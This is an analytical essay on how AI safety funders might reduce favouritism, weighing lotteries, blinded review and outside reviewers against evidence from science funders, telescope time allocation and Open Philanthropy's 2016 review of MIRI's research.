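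Interim results for all non-white applicants showed a larger improvement in their chances. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that their share of applications rose from 25% to 35%, and their share of awards from 19% to 34%. They had been about 70% as likely as other applicants to win, and were now about 96% as likely. Slightly over half of their increase in awards came from more applications, and the rest from better chances. A draw gives everyone who passes the check the same chance, so any remaining gap must come from the check or from luck.

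The academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said he hadn't expected the lottery to change who applied. He thought that adopting something so radical sent a signal to people who had previously ruled themselves out. That matters for AI safety, where researchers without connections may assume that a funder isn't interested in them. But if the number of grants stayed the same while applications rose from 600 to 1,100, each applicant's chance of getting one fell by about 45%.

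The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education held a lottery before peer review, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025). It asked applicants for an outline of at most 1,500 characters, checked that they were eligible, drew 500 at random and invited only those to write a full proposal. Researchers from the University of Lübeck and a Max Planck institute found that, compared with the foundation's earlier process, the number of women applying rose by 10% and the number of funded projects by women rose by 23%. They also estimated that the new process cost 68% less, counting the time of applicants, reviewers and staff.

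The 23% is a rise in the number of projects, so the headline's reference to "success rates" overstates it. If 10% more women applied and women won 23% more grants, their grants per applicant rose by about 12%. Part of that could reflect a change in the foundation's budget, since the study compared one scheme before and after. The draw may not have caused the increase. Sören Krach, one of the researchers, thought that long proposals deter people with little spare time or job security, and a funder can ask for short outlines without a lottery. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did something similar for its Alignment Project, shortlisting 101 of over 800 applications for full proposals.

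The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German science funder, offers better evidence about the draw because its applicants changed little. Its "Experiment!" programme for risky ideas in science and engineering received over 5,000 applications and made 183 grants. Programme staff produced a shortlist, and an outside jury that didn't know the applicants' names sorted it into "top", "entry in lottery" and "not fundable". The foundation then drew from the first two groups. DORA, which campaigns for better research assessment, reported on a talk by one of the foundation's programme directors in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*. According to that report, the foundation funded more women and more early-career researchers after adding the draw, but DORA gives no figures for either.

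### Draws that decide only close cases

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots to break ties. In a 2022 paper listed by CoARA, Rachel Heyard and three colleagues proposed using a statistical ranking to identify the proposals too close to the funding line for reviewers' scores to separate, and drawing lots only among those. This protects the strongest applications from bad luck. It also preserves most of any advantage applicants get from knowing the reviewers, because reviewers' scores still decide every other case.

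The Leeds trial shows how few decisions such a draw may affect. Randomly assigned pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 26 new applications for money to improve research culture. They rejected 14 and funded the six that got a yes to every question. The other six missed one of the less important criteria and went into the draw, but the university had money for only one of them. It also funded five follow-up projects without a draw, so chance decided one of the 12 awards.

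### Does a draw fund a wider range of ideas?

More women or ethnic minority researchers may bring different ideas, but counting them doesn't measure how varied the ideas are. Shah said the British Academy's lottery had funded a wider range of projects, including more that "go against the stream", but he gave no figures. Thomas and colleagues mention only the "potential" for a broader range of ideas.

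The Volkswagen Foundation came closest to measuring variety, using the research field that applicants named on their forms. Under anonymous review alone, large fields won grants in proportion to their applications. With the draw, small fields also won their proportional share more often. This suggests that reviewers had been passing over unusual subjects even when they didn't know who the applicants were, much as Boudreau and colleagues found with highly novel medical proposals. But research field is an imperfect measure of variety, because a project in a small field can be conventional and a large field can contain many competing approaches.

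In theory, a lottery funds the same mix of ideas, on average, as the pool it draws from. This helps approaches that evaluators find acceptable but unexciting. If three of 91 applications take a rare approach and evaluators always rank them just below the funding line, that approach is never funded. If 33 of the 91 were chosen at random, at least one of the three would win a grant about 75% of the time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, by contrast, favours ideas that one evaluator loves.

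If evaluators' shared priors lead them to dismiss an approach, proposals that take it won't pass the quality check and enter the draw. A lottery among all eligible applicants could fund them, and so could a partial lottery that checked only whether a proposal was clear, feasible and safe. Even then, a small draw can leave out a rare approach by chance, as it would a quarter of the time in the example. A funder could avoid this by sorting applications by approach and holding a separate draw for each, but someone would have to choose the categories.

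### The grantmaking.ai round

The $1 million round that grantmaking.ai ran in 2026 was similar in size to these schemes, but people made every decision. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for work to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently harms humanity's prospects. *We're building grantmaking.ai* explains that large funders find it hard to assess such small grants cheaply, even though such a grant can transform the prospects of an independent researcher or a new project. The organisers wanted to decide within weeks instead of months. Individuals could apply without a legal entity, including for help changing careers.

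Three people reviewed the applications. Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research firm Arb, said he was looking for work including critiques, model tests and "weird maybe-cool ideas". Ryan Kidd runs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, so he may well have known many of the applicants. Marcus Abramovitch, the Manifund grantmaker, was the third reviewer. The priority deadline was July 13, and the organisers aimed to finish by July 28. A reviewer who did all the reading in those 15 days would have had to read 29 applications a day, even after the initial screening.

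| Stage | Applications | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 581 | |
| Left after screening | 438 | 75% |
| Endorsed by reviewers | 91 | 21% |
| Funded | 33 | 36% |

The organisers promised to publish all applications, reviews and decisions, which would let outsiders look for favouritism. But they let reviewers see one another's reviews and scores, so one reviewer's opinion of a friend could have influenced the other two. Grantees had to post public updates every quarter. The organisers had hoped to grant about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on August 14, they said they had many ideas but needed time to settle their plans. As of November 1, Manifund listed no second round.

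### What would chance have cost?

Suppose the organisers had drawn the 33 winners at random from the 91 endorsed applications. How much value they would have lost depends on how well the reviewers could have ranked the 91. Suppose the projects' true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s*. If the reviewers score every project and fund the top 33, the winners' scores will average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for the pool. Only some of that reflects real value, because some of the winners just got lucky scores. Let *r* be the correlation between score and true value within the pool. (In the formula for panels, *r* was the correlation between evaluators' errors.) The average gain per grant from ranking, compared with a draw, is then:

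1.03 × *r* × *s*

If the scores are meaningless, *r* is 0 and ranking gains nothing. The table assumes that the average endorsed project is worth 100 and that *s* is 50.

| *r* | Average value, top 33 by score | Average value, random draw | Value lost by drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 126 | 100 | 20% |

Drawing lots would waste the equivalent of about $50,000 of the $1 million if *r* is 0.1, and about $200,000 if it is 0.5.

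Nobody seems to have measured *r* for AI safety grants. It is probably lower among endorsed applications than among all applications, because reviewers have already removed the ones they could tell were weak. If their scores correlated at 0.5 with true value across all 438 applications, and they endorsed the 91 highest-scoring ones, the correlation within those 91 would be only about 0.26. A draw would then lose about 12% of the value.

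This may also help explain some disappointing results from medical research. DORA's *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* summarises a talk in which the statistician Adrian Barnett cited a study of a large NIH scheme where scores were only weakly correlated with later citations. That study could follow only grants the NIH had funded, as could the one in which Li and a colleague found that scores did predict citations. A weak correlation among funded grants is a good reason to draw lots near the funding line, but it gives little support for dropping the quality check.

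The check produces most of the benefit of reviewing applications. The next table compares several designs for choosing 33 of the 438 applications. It assumes that scores have a correlation of 0.5 with value across all 438, and that reviewers pass the highest-scoring applications. The gain is how much more valuable the average grant is than under a completely random choice, in standard deviations of value among the 438.

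| Design | Applications reviewed | Gain per grant |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 33 from all 438 | 0 | 0 |
| Review all, draw 33 from the best 91 | 438 | 0.69 |
| Draw 200 for review, fund the best 33 | 200 | 0.75 |
| Fund the best 20, draw 13 from the next 26 | 438 | 0.92 |
| Fund the best 33 | 438 | 0.94 |

The partial lottery keeps about 73% of the gain from full ranking, and the tie-break keeps 98%. A lottery before review does slightly better than the partial lottery with less than half as many reviews, although the partial lottery's yes-or-no checks may take less time than precise scores. The lottery before review does much less to limit the influence of reviewers' ties to applicants, because reviewers still choose the winners.

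### Why outsized successes raise the stakes

A bell curve describes projects poorly if a few enormous successes account for most of the good. Suppose one of the 91 endorsed projects is worth 100 and the others are worth 1 each. A draw for 33 grants funds the valuable project 36% of the time, and the grants are worth 69 in total on average. If reviewers can get that project into their top 33 just 60% of the time, their grants are worth 92 on average. The draw therefore loses about a quarter of the value that the reviewers' choices would produce.

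But if evaluators can't recognise such projects, a draw does no worse than they would, and if they tend to reject them, it does better. Manifold's *Austin's Scores* looks back on a round of small grants in which investors chose the projects. Three projects accounted for almost all the value. The judge recalled that the first had seemed very promising from the start, but he had thought the second too geeky and the third so grandiose that it looked like a scam. He doubted that the investors, including himself, had been good at picking winners. A partial lottery would have helped the geeky project if it passed the check, but it would probably not have helped the one that looked like a scam.

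The Volkswagen Foundation compared the projects its jury chose with those that won in the draw and found very similar results for publications, patents and effects on careers. That is encouraging, but less surprising because the draw included proposals the jury had rated "top". With only 183 grants in the whole programme, the foundation could also easily have missed a difference in how often projects became huge successes.

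In the discussion after Barnett's talk, funders considered giving reviewers a "golden ticket" that guarantees funding for one especially promising proposal. This would let a reviewer back a project she understands better than her colleagues do, regardless of the draw, but it would also make it easy for her to fund a friend. A funder that issues golden tickets should ban their use on anyone with a close tie to the reviewer, and publish who used each one and why.

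### Accountability, founders and weak applications

Evaluators don't have to justify the result of a draw. A donor who gave money because she trusted a fund manager's judgement may reasonably feel cheated if he chooses grants by lottery. But the funder can still explain why each application passed or failed the quality check, and anyone can verify the draw if the funder publishes its method. Applicants can learn more from this than from an ordinary rejection. Shah said that people who lost in the British Academy's draw could tell their universities that they had passed the quality check.

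Some applicants accept a lottery more readily than others. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses one for its Explorer Grants. A proposal enters the draw if most reviewers agree that it could transform its field and that it is exploratory but viable. In a survey of applicants, 63% favoured this method, provided that reviewers first removed ineligible applications and the rest were roughly equal in merit. Support was higher among those who had won. At Leeds, three of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire said that the element of chance had put them off, and none said it had encouraged them.

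The Leeds organisers also reserved the right to repeat the draw if chance favoured an already privileged group. They didn't need to, but such a rule weakens the main advantage of a lottery, because someone has to decide which results are unacceptable, and that person may know who lost. Separate draws for different groups would achieve the same aim without letting anyone reject a result after seeing it.

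Lotteries can do little for active grantmaking, because a funder can only draw from a list, and a founder whom nobody has approached isn't on one. Even if funders decided every open application by lottery, most of the field's largest decisions would not change. A funder could draw from a list of nominees, but the nominations would depend on whom the nominators knew.

A lottery may also attract people with weak proposals, since they have a better chance in a draw than in a ranking. The risk is greatest if everyone eligible enters the draw, because somebody could then triple her chances by sending in three applications, which AI models could write in minutes. Coefficient Giving already filters out submissions to Project Tailwind that appear to be AI-generated. Limiting each person to one application would help, as would a real quality check. Barnett said that applicants for the New Zealand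 grants spent about as long on their proposals as before because they still had to get past reviewers. At the British Academy, the share of applications that passed the quality check stayed at around 60% in each round, so the extra applicants can't mostly have sent weak proposals.

### Which AI safety grants could suit a lottery?

A lottery makes most sense when a funder has many small, similar applications, can't reliably rank the good ones and could do little harm by funding the wrong one. Grants for career changes or a few months of independent research often fit this description. The first round of the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept human correction, may fit it too. The fund awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Because the applicants all worked on the same problem, the choice among good proposals may have depended heavily on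 the taste of a few evaluators.

Renewals are less suitable for a lottery because the funder has already seen the grantee's work. Similarly, Leeds left its follow-up projects out of the draw because they had already had pilot funding. Projects that might do serious harm, such as publishing methods that could also make AI more dangerous, should be open to veto before any draw. Choosing the founder of a $20 million organisation by lot would be reckless, though a funder could still toss a coin between two finalists whom its evaluators couldn't separate.

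Choosing among finalists at random loses less when a funder can support most of them. UK AISI's Alignment Project, a mid-sized programme, shortlisted 101 proposals and named 60 first grantees. If it had drawn 60 of the 101 at random, the expected loss would have been about 0.65 × *r* × *s* per grant, compared with 1.03 × *r* × *s* in the grantmaking.ai round.

An alternative to a lottery is to fund all 91 endorsed projects. At the round's average of about $30,000, this would have cost about $2.8 million. The extra $1.8 million is less than 0.1% of what the thirteen funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. If reviewers believe that all 91 are worth funding, finding another donor would be better than a draw. However, some of the projects may have been too weak for other funders, and the reviewers might not have funded every project they endorsed even if the round had had more money.

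A draw could be especially useful when everyone who understands an application has a tie to the applicant. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the grants programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications. The programme turned down some good ideas because of "complicated conflicts of interest" and others because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. A funder could ask someone without a tie to the applicant to check such applications for obvious faults, then enter those that pass in a small draw, instead of rejecting them or letting a friend decide. It would fund some good projects that it now rejects, and nobody could say that friendship had determined which ones it chose.

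Even one round decided by lottery would also help to measure *r*. Evaluators would score every application that passed the check, seal the scores, draw the winners and later compare the scores with the results. In an ordinary round, evaluators can compare results only among projects they scored highly, which hides much of the scores' predictive power. With 33 grants, chance would typically shift the measured correlation by about 0.18, so after one round evaluators could probably distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero, but not one of 0.1.

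It is hard to find a result to measure. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* suggests asking whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor will have taken a costly, publicly documented action that relies on the project's work. This question would apply to most AI safety projects, and no one would have to estimate how much catastrophe a project had prevented. But the measure is a proxy for uptake by influential people in the field, who may be quicker to use the work of people they know. A well-connected grantee could then score well both before and after the grant because of those connections.

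## Would hiding applicants' names help?

Blinding hides whose work evaluators are judging but, unlike a lottery, leaves the final choice to them. Science funders have tested several versions, mostly to reduce racial or gender bias. None of the main tests measured friendships between reviewers and applicants, so their results apply only indirectly to the ties in AI safety.

### What each design hides

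| Design | What evaluators can't see | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Full blinding | Names, employers, referees and track record, until the decision | The idea, methods and budget |
| Two-stage blinding | The same, until they have scored the idea | The team, once the scores are fixed |
| Hiding selected facts | Only what the funder removes, such as first names | Everything else, often including a CV |

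Two-stage blinding also gives a funder a record of how much names affect scores. If evaluators lock in a first score before seeing the team and must explain any later change, the funder can check whether scores tend to rise for applicants the evaluators know.

### The NIH experiment

*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) examined full blinding using 1,200 real NIH applications. Of these, 400 were led by Black scientists, 400 were from White scientists and matched the first group on original score, career stage and other characteristics, and 400 were a random sample from White scientists. Staff removed names, institutions and other clues to the applicants' identities. Three new reviewers then scored each original application and three others scored the redacted version, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

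| Lead applicant | Original | Redacted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 | 0.04 worse |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | 0.16 worse |
| White, random sample | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.25 worse |

Redaction halved the score gap between Black applicants and matched White applicants because the White applicants' scores got worse, while Black applicants' scores barely changed. The result is uncertain because the researchers' preplanned test, on the matched groups, was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), although a later test using the random sample was.

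Lowering one group's scores can still help the other, because applicants compete for a fixed budget. The NIH funds about 11,000 of 55,000 applications a year, according to *Blinding peer review* (Taffe, 2021). If it funded only the best-scoring 20% and scores followed a bell curve, the original gap of 0.2 standard deviations would give a White applicant about a 20% chance of funding and a Black applicant about 15%. Halving the gap would raise the Black applicant's chance to about 17%.

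Nakamura and colleagues offered two explanations for the worse scores. Reviewers may have been giving well-known scientists credit for their reputations, in which case blinding made the scores fairer. Or the applications may have stopped making sense without the names, for instance because a leading expert in a technique hadn't described it in detail. In that case, applicants would soon learn to include such details, and the gap might return. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because its applicants had all expected reviewers to know who they were.

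### Telescopes that hid the applicants

Astronomers compete for time on the Hubble Space Telescope by writing proposals, which panels of other astronomers rank. After finding that men succeeded more often than women, the Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the competition, began hiding some details about applicants. It took the lead applicant's name off the front page, then replaced first names with initials, then listed the team alphabetically. In 2018, for the 26th yearly cycle, it removed all names and required applicants to write their proposals anonymously. The table uses success rates collected in *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024).

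| Hubble cycles | What the institute hid | Men's success rate | Women's success rate | Men's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–21 | Nothing | 23.5% | 18.1% | 30% |
| 22–25 | Selected facts | 25.1% | 22.2% | 13% |
| 26–29 | The whole team | 16.2% | 14.8% | 9% |

The institute's director, Sembach (2021), reported in *STScI Dual-Anonymous Peer Reviews* that hiding selected facts had made no significant difference, whereas full anonymity had cut the average gap from 5 percentage points to 1. That contrast is doubtful because, in the longer record, most of the narrowing came before full anonymity. Johnson and Kirk (2020) analyzed 15,545 proposals in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* and also found a smaller gap after the changes began. But only the last of their five "dual-anonymous" cycles was fully anonymous, and that cycle was unusual because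 it focused on medium and large observing proposals and archive projects (Reid, *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*).

Factors other than blinding, such as reviewers' growing awareness of the gap between men and women, may also have narrowed it. Men had a 10% relative advantage in winning observing time on XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope that didn't use dual-anonymous review. Hubble's gap was about the same when the whole team's names were hidden.

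Experience with Hubble telescope proposals suggests that a funder has to hide applicants' identities during the discussion as well as the written scoring. In the two cycles before full anonymity, reviewers' preliminary grades showed no systematic gender difference, but the final results still favoured men. Observers found that about 60% of the discussions in one of those cycles touched on the team's qualifications, past work or citations. Strolger, in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*, describes this focus as a possible source of the bias. Each panel now has an observer who can stop any talk about the applicants.

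The Hubble result most relevant to AI safety is the increase in successful proposals from newcomers. In cycles 19 to 25, between 2% and 13% of successful proposals came from people who had never led one before. Under full anonymity, the share reached 28% in cycle 27 and 33% in cycle 28. The number of successful newcomers also rose, from 21 in cycle 25 to 55 in cycle 28, though the total number of successful proposals halved.

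ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, had a less dramatic result. In 2019 it shuffled the list of team members so that reviewers couldn't tell who led a proposal, and in 2021 it hid the whole team. *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (Carpenter, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) found that people who applied every cycle lost their usual lead in the rankings, while second-time applicants moved up. This shift began in 2019, before ALMA introduced a new review format alongside full anonymity, so the format can't have been the only cause. But first-time applicants still ranked lowest, and newcomers' share of the winners stayed at around 30%, the level Hubble had only just reached.

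Blinding at ALMA seems to have reduced the advantage of being well known, but not the advantage of knowing how to write a good proposal. It also had little gender gap left to close. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) found similar rankings for men and women under both the old and new review formats.

### How often do reviewers guess the applicant?

In the NIH experiment, reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of the redacted reviews. They made no guess in 72%, and were right 78% of the time when they did guess. If each of three reviewers independently had a 22% chance of identifying an applicant, at least one would identify the applicant 52% of the time.

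Conference reviewers have had similar success guessing who wrote anonymized papers. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) covers three conferences on software and programming languages. Depending on the conference, 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess, but each paper had several reviewers, and at least one of them correctly named an author for 25% to 56% of papers. Reviewers who considered themselves experts guessed more often than others and were about as accurate, so they identified more authors. Identifying authors may be even easier in machine learning, where researchers often post their papers online before review.

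Reviewers can now also ask an AI model to guess a hidden name. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model a paper's title and abstract and a list of five possible authors. It ranked the right one first 42% of the time. Twenty researchers given the same kind of task were right 11% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from random guessing, so they are a poor benchmark. The model's success depended on the other candidates. When they worked on very similar topics, its shortlist averaged 2.8 names and included the author 51% of the time, slightly less often than a random shortlist of that length would.

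That is reassuring for a short summary of a project that several groups might propose. But Gloire and Mitra used an older model, and a full application contains far more clues than an abstract. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named who wrote 32 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and between 27 and 28 on average after another model had reworded the stories. It did much worse with less familiar writers, identifying 17% of Reddit accounts from their posts, and 10% after rewording.

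Many AI safety researchers publish their ideas on blogs and forums, so the best-known ones may be easy to identify from their writing. Using a pseudonym wouldn't necessarily protect them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that could link pseudonymous accounts to real people. An evaluator would have to break the rules to use such a tool, but might never be caught.

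### Blinding in a small field

An AI safety evaluator may not need a tool to identify an applicant. If only two groups work on a particular method, the proposal's subject nearly reveals who applied. The evaluator may also have read the applicant's public plan or commented on an early draft.

Blinding is therefore likely to fail most often when the applicant and evaluator are close. In the earlier example, a project worth 65 had a 69% chance of a grant if it came from a stranger and 95% if it came from a favoured acquaintance. Suppose the evaluator recognises 90% of her close friends' applications but only 20% of those from people she has met once or twice, and favours everyone she recognises equally. Hiding names would then lower a close friend's chance only to 92%, but a distant acquaintance's to 74%.

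This is nearly the opposite of what a funder should want, because strong ties were the harmful ones in the Spanish promotion exams. A funder that blinds applications should therefore still require reviewers to recuse themselves when they have close ties to an applicant.

Recusal and blinding can work together, but someone other than the evaluator has to see the names. Hubble's organisers keep track of who is involved in each proposal. Panellists identify their close collaborators and competitors in advance, and leave the room when a proposal involves one of them. An AI safety funder could have an administrator compare applicants with each evaluator's list of relationships, then assign applications to evaluators without a conflict.

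### Do evaluators need to know the track record?

Evaluators often object that their decisions depend on judging the applicant, so hiding the applicant's identity would remove their best evidence. Several funders include the applicant's ability or track record in their criteria. UK AISI assessed all 800-plus submissions to its Alignment Project partly on the team's capability. The terms of Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* allowed career changes and exploratory work if the applicant's past accomplishments justified them.

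Hubble's two-stage process partly tests the objection. After ranking the proposals on their science, reviewers looked at a statement of each team's expertise and judged only whether the team was qualified. By February 2021, they had not found any team unqualified. Jones (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, later told reviewers that they would not see these statements and should assume that the team could do the work.

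AI safety funders can't safely assume the same. Someone who wins time on Hubble gets data from a telescope that other people run, but an AI safety grantee may have to hire staff, manage a budget and change direction when an experiment fails. Relevant experience was also associated with success in Sempere's review of past grants.

Assessing people may introduce more bias than assessing projects. Johnson and Kirk describe a Canadian study of nearly 24,000 health research applications. Women did as well as men in a programme that focused on the science, but worse in one that focused on the scientist. Applicants chose which programme to enter, so the women in the two programmes may have differed.

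Evaluators can also learn about a track record without learning a name. A form could state that the applicant has two years of relevant experience and finished her last funded project on time, and an administrator could verify both facts. More detail would be more useful, but a line such as "led a 2025 paper on detecting deception in language models" would identify her to anyone in the field.

The right design therefore depends on what the money is for.

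| Grant | How much the person matters | Most suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Career development | A great deal, since the plan may be short and likely to change | Hide names, universities and referees, but show experience and a sample of work |
| Defined project | Somewhat, mainly for whether the team can carry it out | Two-stage blinding |
| Whole organisation | Almost entirely, since its leaders and record are what the funder is buying | None |

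A familiar name may do the most harm in career grants, because many applicants have little else to show. An anonymous work sample, such as a short critique of a published paper that every applicant receives, would let applicants the evaluators don't know show their ability. For a new organisation, evaluators need to know whether the founders can lead people, so hiding their names would mostly delay the real assessment.

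Some programmes choose the person before any proposal exists. FAR AI's *Grantmaking* page explains that the organisation had little capacity to evaluate applications, so it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. Its evaluators could still read the proposals without seeing names, but that would not help a good researcher whom no nominator knew.

### What would blinding have cost the $1 million round?

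At one hour each, redacting the 438 applications left after screening in the grantmaking.ai round would take 438 hours. Finishing within the 15-day review period would require nearly four people working eight hours a day, including weekends.

NIH staff needed much longer, spending 2 to 8 hours redacting each application and another 2 to 4 checking it, though NIH applications are long and technical. The table compares redaction at both rates with asking applicants to write an anonymous first page. It assumes that each of the 581 applicants takes half an hour to write the page, that staff spend five minutes checking each page that passes screening, and that staff time costs $50 an hour.

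| Method | Staff hours | Staff cost | Applicants' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff redact, one hour each | 438 | $22,000 | 0 |
| Staff redact and check at the NIH's pace | 1,752–5,256 | $88,000–$263,000 | 0 |
| Applicants write an anonymous page | 37 | $1,800 | 290 |

Spending one hour redacting each application would cost less in total than one average grant of about $30,000. At the NIH's pace, redaction would cost the equivalent of three to nine grants. An AI model could remove names and employers much faster, but somebody would still have to check for clues it missed.

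The anonymous page is the better choice because it takes the funder little work and applicants know which details identify them. Hubble's applicants must cite their own papers as if someone else had written them, and may not write phrases such as "our recent analysis". They have managed this well, and by 2021 the institute had disqualified only a few of thousands of proposals. An anonymous page could also hide names from the person who does the initial screening, which redacting the remaining 438 applications would not do.

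The three reviewers could then score the 438 pages and choose about 91 before seeing names and full applications. The organisers would have to give up some openness, though, by delaying the promised publication of the applications until the reviewers had sealed their first scores. Otherwise, a reviewer could find out who wrote an anonymous page by searching for a sentence from it.

### Fairness, legitimacy and idea diversity

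Blinding is likely to improve fairness most for a stranger with a well-defined project, because the evaluator doesn't know which of the competing proposals come from people they have met. It does less for a stranger whose proposal is poorly presented. In the NIH experiment, applications that reviewers found well organised and easy to follow scored markedly better. An applicant with friends in the field can ask them to read her draft and tell her what evaluators like, and hiding her name doesn't remove that help.

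The gain in legitimacy depends on whether the blinding works. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) reports a critic's argument that blinding is often "review theater", which organisers adopt instead of harder changes such as choosing more representative reviewers. The critic accepted that it might still make people feel the process was fair. But if evaluators can recognise most applicants while donors and outsiders believe they can't, the process is less fair than it seems. A funder could avoid misleading anyone by asking evaluators to guess who the applicant is after they score each page, as the NIH experiment did, and publishing how often they were right.

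Hiding names does nothing about shared assumptions, and reviewers in Boudreau's medical competition still gave low scores to the most novel ideas when names were hidden. Newcomers may bring new ideas, but Hubble's figures only count new people and don't measure whether they brought new kinds of research.

Blinding could even narrow the range of ideas funded. An evaluator may give a strange proposal a second look because the applicant has been right before, and without the name it may just seem confused. Under two-stage blinding, a funder could let evaluators rescue a few rejected proposals after seeing who wrote them. Evaluators would probably rescue some of their friends' proposals, so the funder should require a written reason each time and leave the final decision to someone with no tie to the applicant.

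## Would outside reviewers help?

Blinding works poorly when an evaluator can tell whose proposal it is from its subject. A funder could instead have the proposal reviewed by someone who has no reason to care whose it is. AI safety funders have occasionally done this, and the fullest public record comes from 2016, when Open Philanthropy asked academics and its own advisors to assess the same research.

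### Three kinds of distance

An outside reviewer has no social, professional or financial tie to the funder or the applicant, but may still share the funder's beliefs. A reviewer can have personal, financial or intellectual independence without the other two.

| Reviewer | Personal tie | Financial tie | Shares the evaluators' outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher abroad who learned about AI safety from the same blogs as the evaluators but has never met them | No | No | Yes |
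| A sceptical engineer who owns shares in an AI company that the project would investigate | No | Yes | No |
| An economist who doubts that AI is dangerous and is an old friend of the applicant | Yes | No | No |

A reviewer with no friends among the applicants has less reason for favouritism, and one with no money at stake faces less pressure from donors and employers. But neither kind of independence does much to reduce shared assumptions. To reduce those, a funder needs reviewers trained outside the field, who usually know less about it.

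### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI was working on "Agent Foundations", highly theoretical research into how an advanced AI could reason reliably. Open Philanthropy found the work hard to judge because it often fell outside any academic subfield, and few people clearly had the background to assess it.

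MIRI sent five of its best recent results: three finished papers, a draft and a result it hadn't yet written up. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff. This would help show what another new researcher might contribute, and it avoided older work that Paul Christiano, one of the funder's technical advisors, might have collaborated on.

Open Philanthropy gave the two groups of reviewers different questions. It asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. It asked its four advisors how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more work like this would reduce the risk from AI. The email explaining this division appears in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews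 of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) by Soares, then MIRI's executive director.

Two advisors read each of the four written works. Three of the works also had two outside readers each, but Open Philanthropy could find only one suitable outsider for the fourth. No outsider saw the fifth result, because MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The funder's staff and advisors then discussed everything at a day-long meeting.

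The advisors varied in how independent they were of MIRI, and two were close to the funder. Christiano had written a paper with two MIRI researchers. He and another advisor, Dario Amodei, were Karnofsky's housemates in the 2017 OpenAI case, and Karnofsky helped make the MIRI decision.

### What the reviewers concluded

The table summarises the verdicts in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The last column gives Soares's estimate, made before the reviews, of the chance that an outsider would rate each paper "good".

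| Subject of the paper | Outside academics | Funder's advisors | Forecast of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that can reason about its own proof-checking | Impressive, and perhaps 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately | About as promising as other safety proposals, or less | 10% |
| Giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, such as a 1 in 10 chance that a very distant digit of pi is 7 | Apparently correct but not very interesting | At best, no special claim to relevance | 20% |
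| Predicting computations whose results arrive after longer and longer delays | Weak, with gaps in the proofs | Not very difficult to achieve | 8% |

The outsiders were most useful on technical points that other people could check. One reviewer of the third paper listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback, some of which MIRI had missed, and identified specific steps in the main proof that didn't follow. Soares had thought it quite unlikely that anyone would call this result incorrect. In his reply, he mentions the errata MIRI published for the paper.

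The advisors couldn't have replaced the outside reviewers, because both advisors who read the proof-checking paper said they weren't well qualified to judge its technical quality. Only the academic could tell the funder how rare the necessary skills were. But the funder didn't ask the academic whether the work would make AI safer, which the advisors doubted. They strongly agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

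Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better because he had thought about it the longest. He may also have been more generous to people he had worked with. The reviews can't distinguish between these explanations, a common problem when an evaluator knows the applicant.

MIRI had warned that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence that the research was bad. For example, if good research of this kind got a poor review 80% of the time and bad research 95% of the time, a poor review would lower a 50% chance that the research was good to only 46%. However, an outsider did admire the proof-checking paper, so unfamiliar work could impress an academic in the right specialty.

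Soares also thought the other two papers mattered mainly because of how they fitted together. MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable, but said the papers had led directly to a more important result, logical induction. A reviewer who sees only one paper may miss this kind of value. The institute's replies are a useful check on the reviewers, but it drafted them after Open Philanthropy had decided on the grant. An applicant who can reply before the decision has a better chance of correcting a mistake.

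### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

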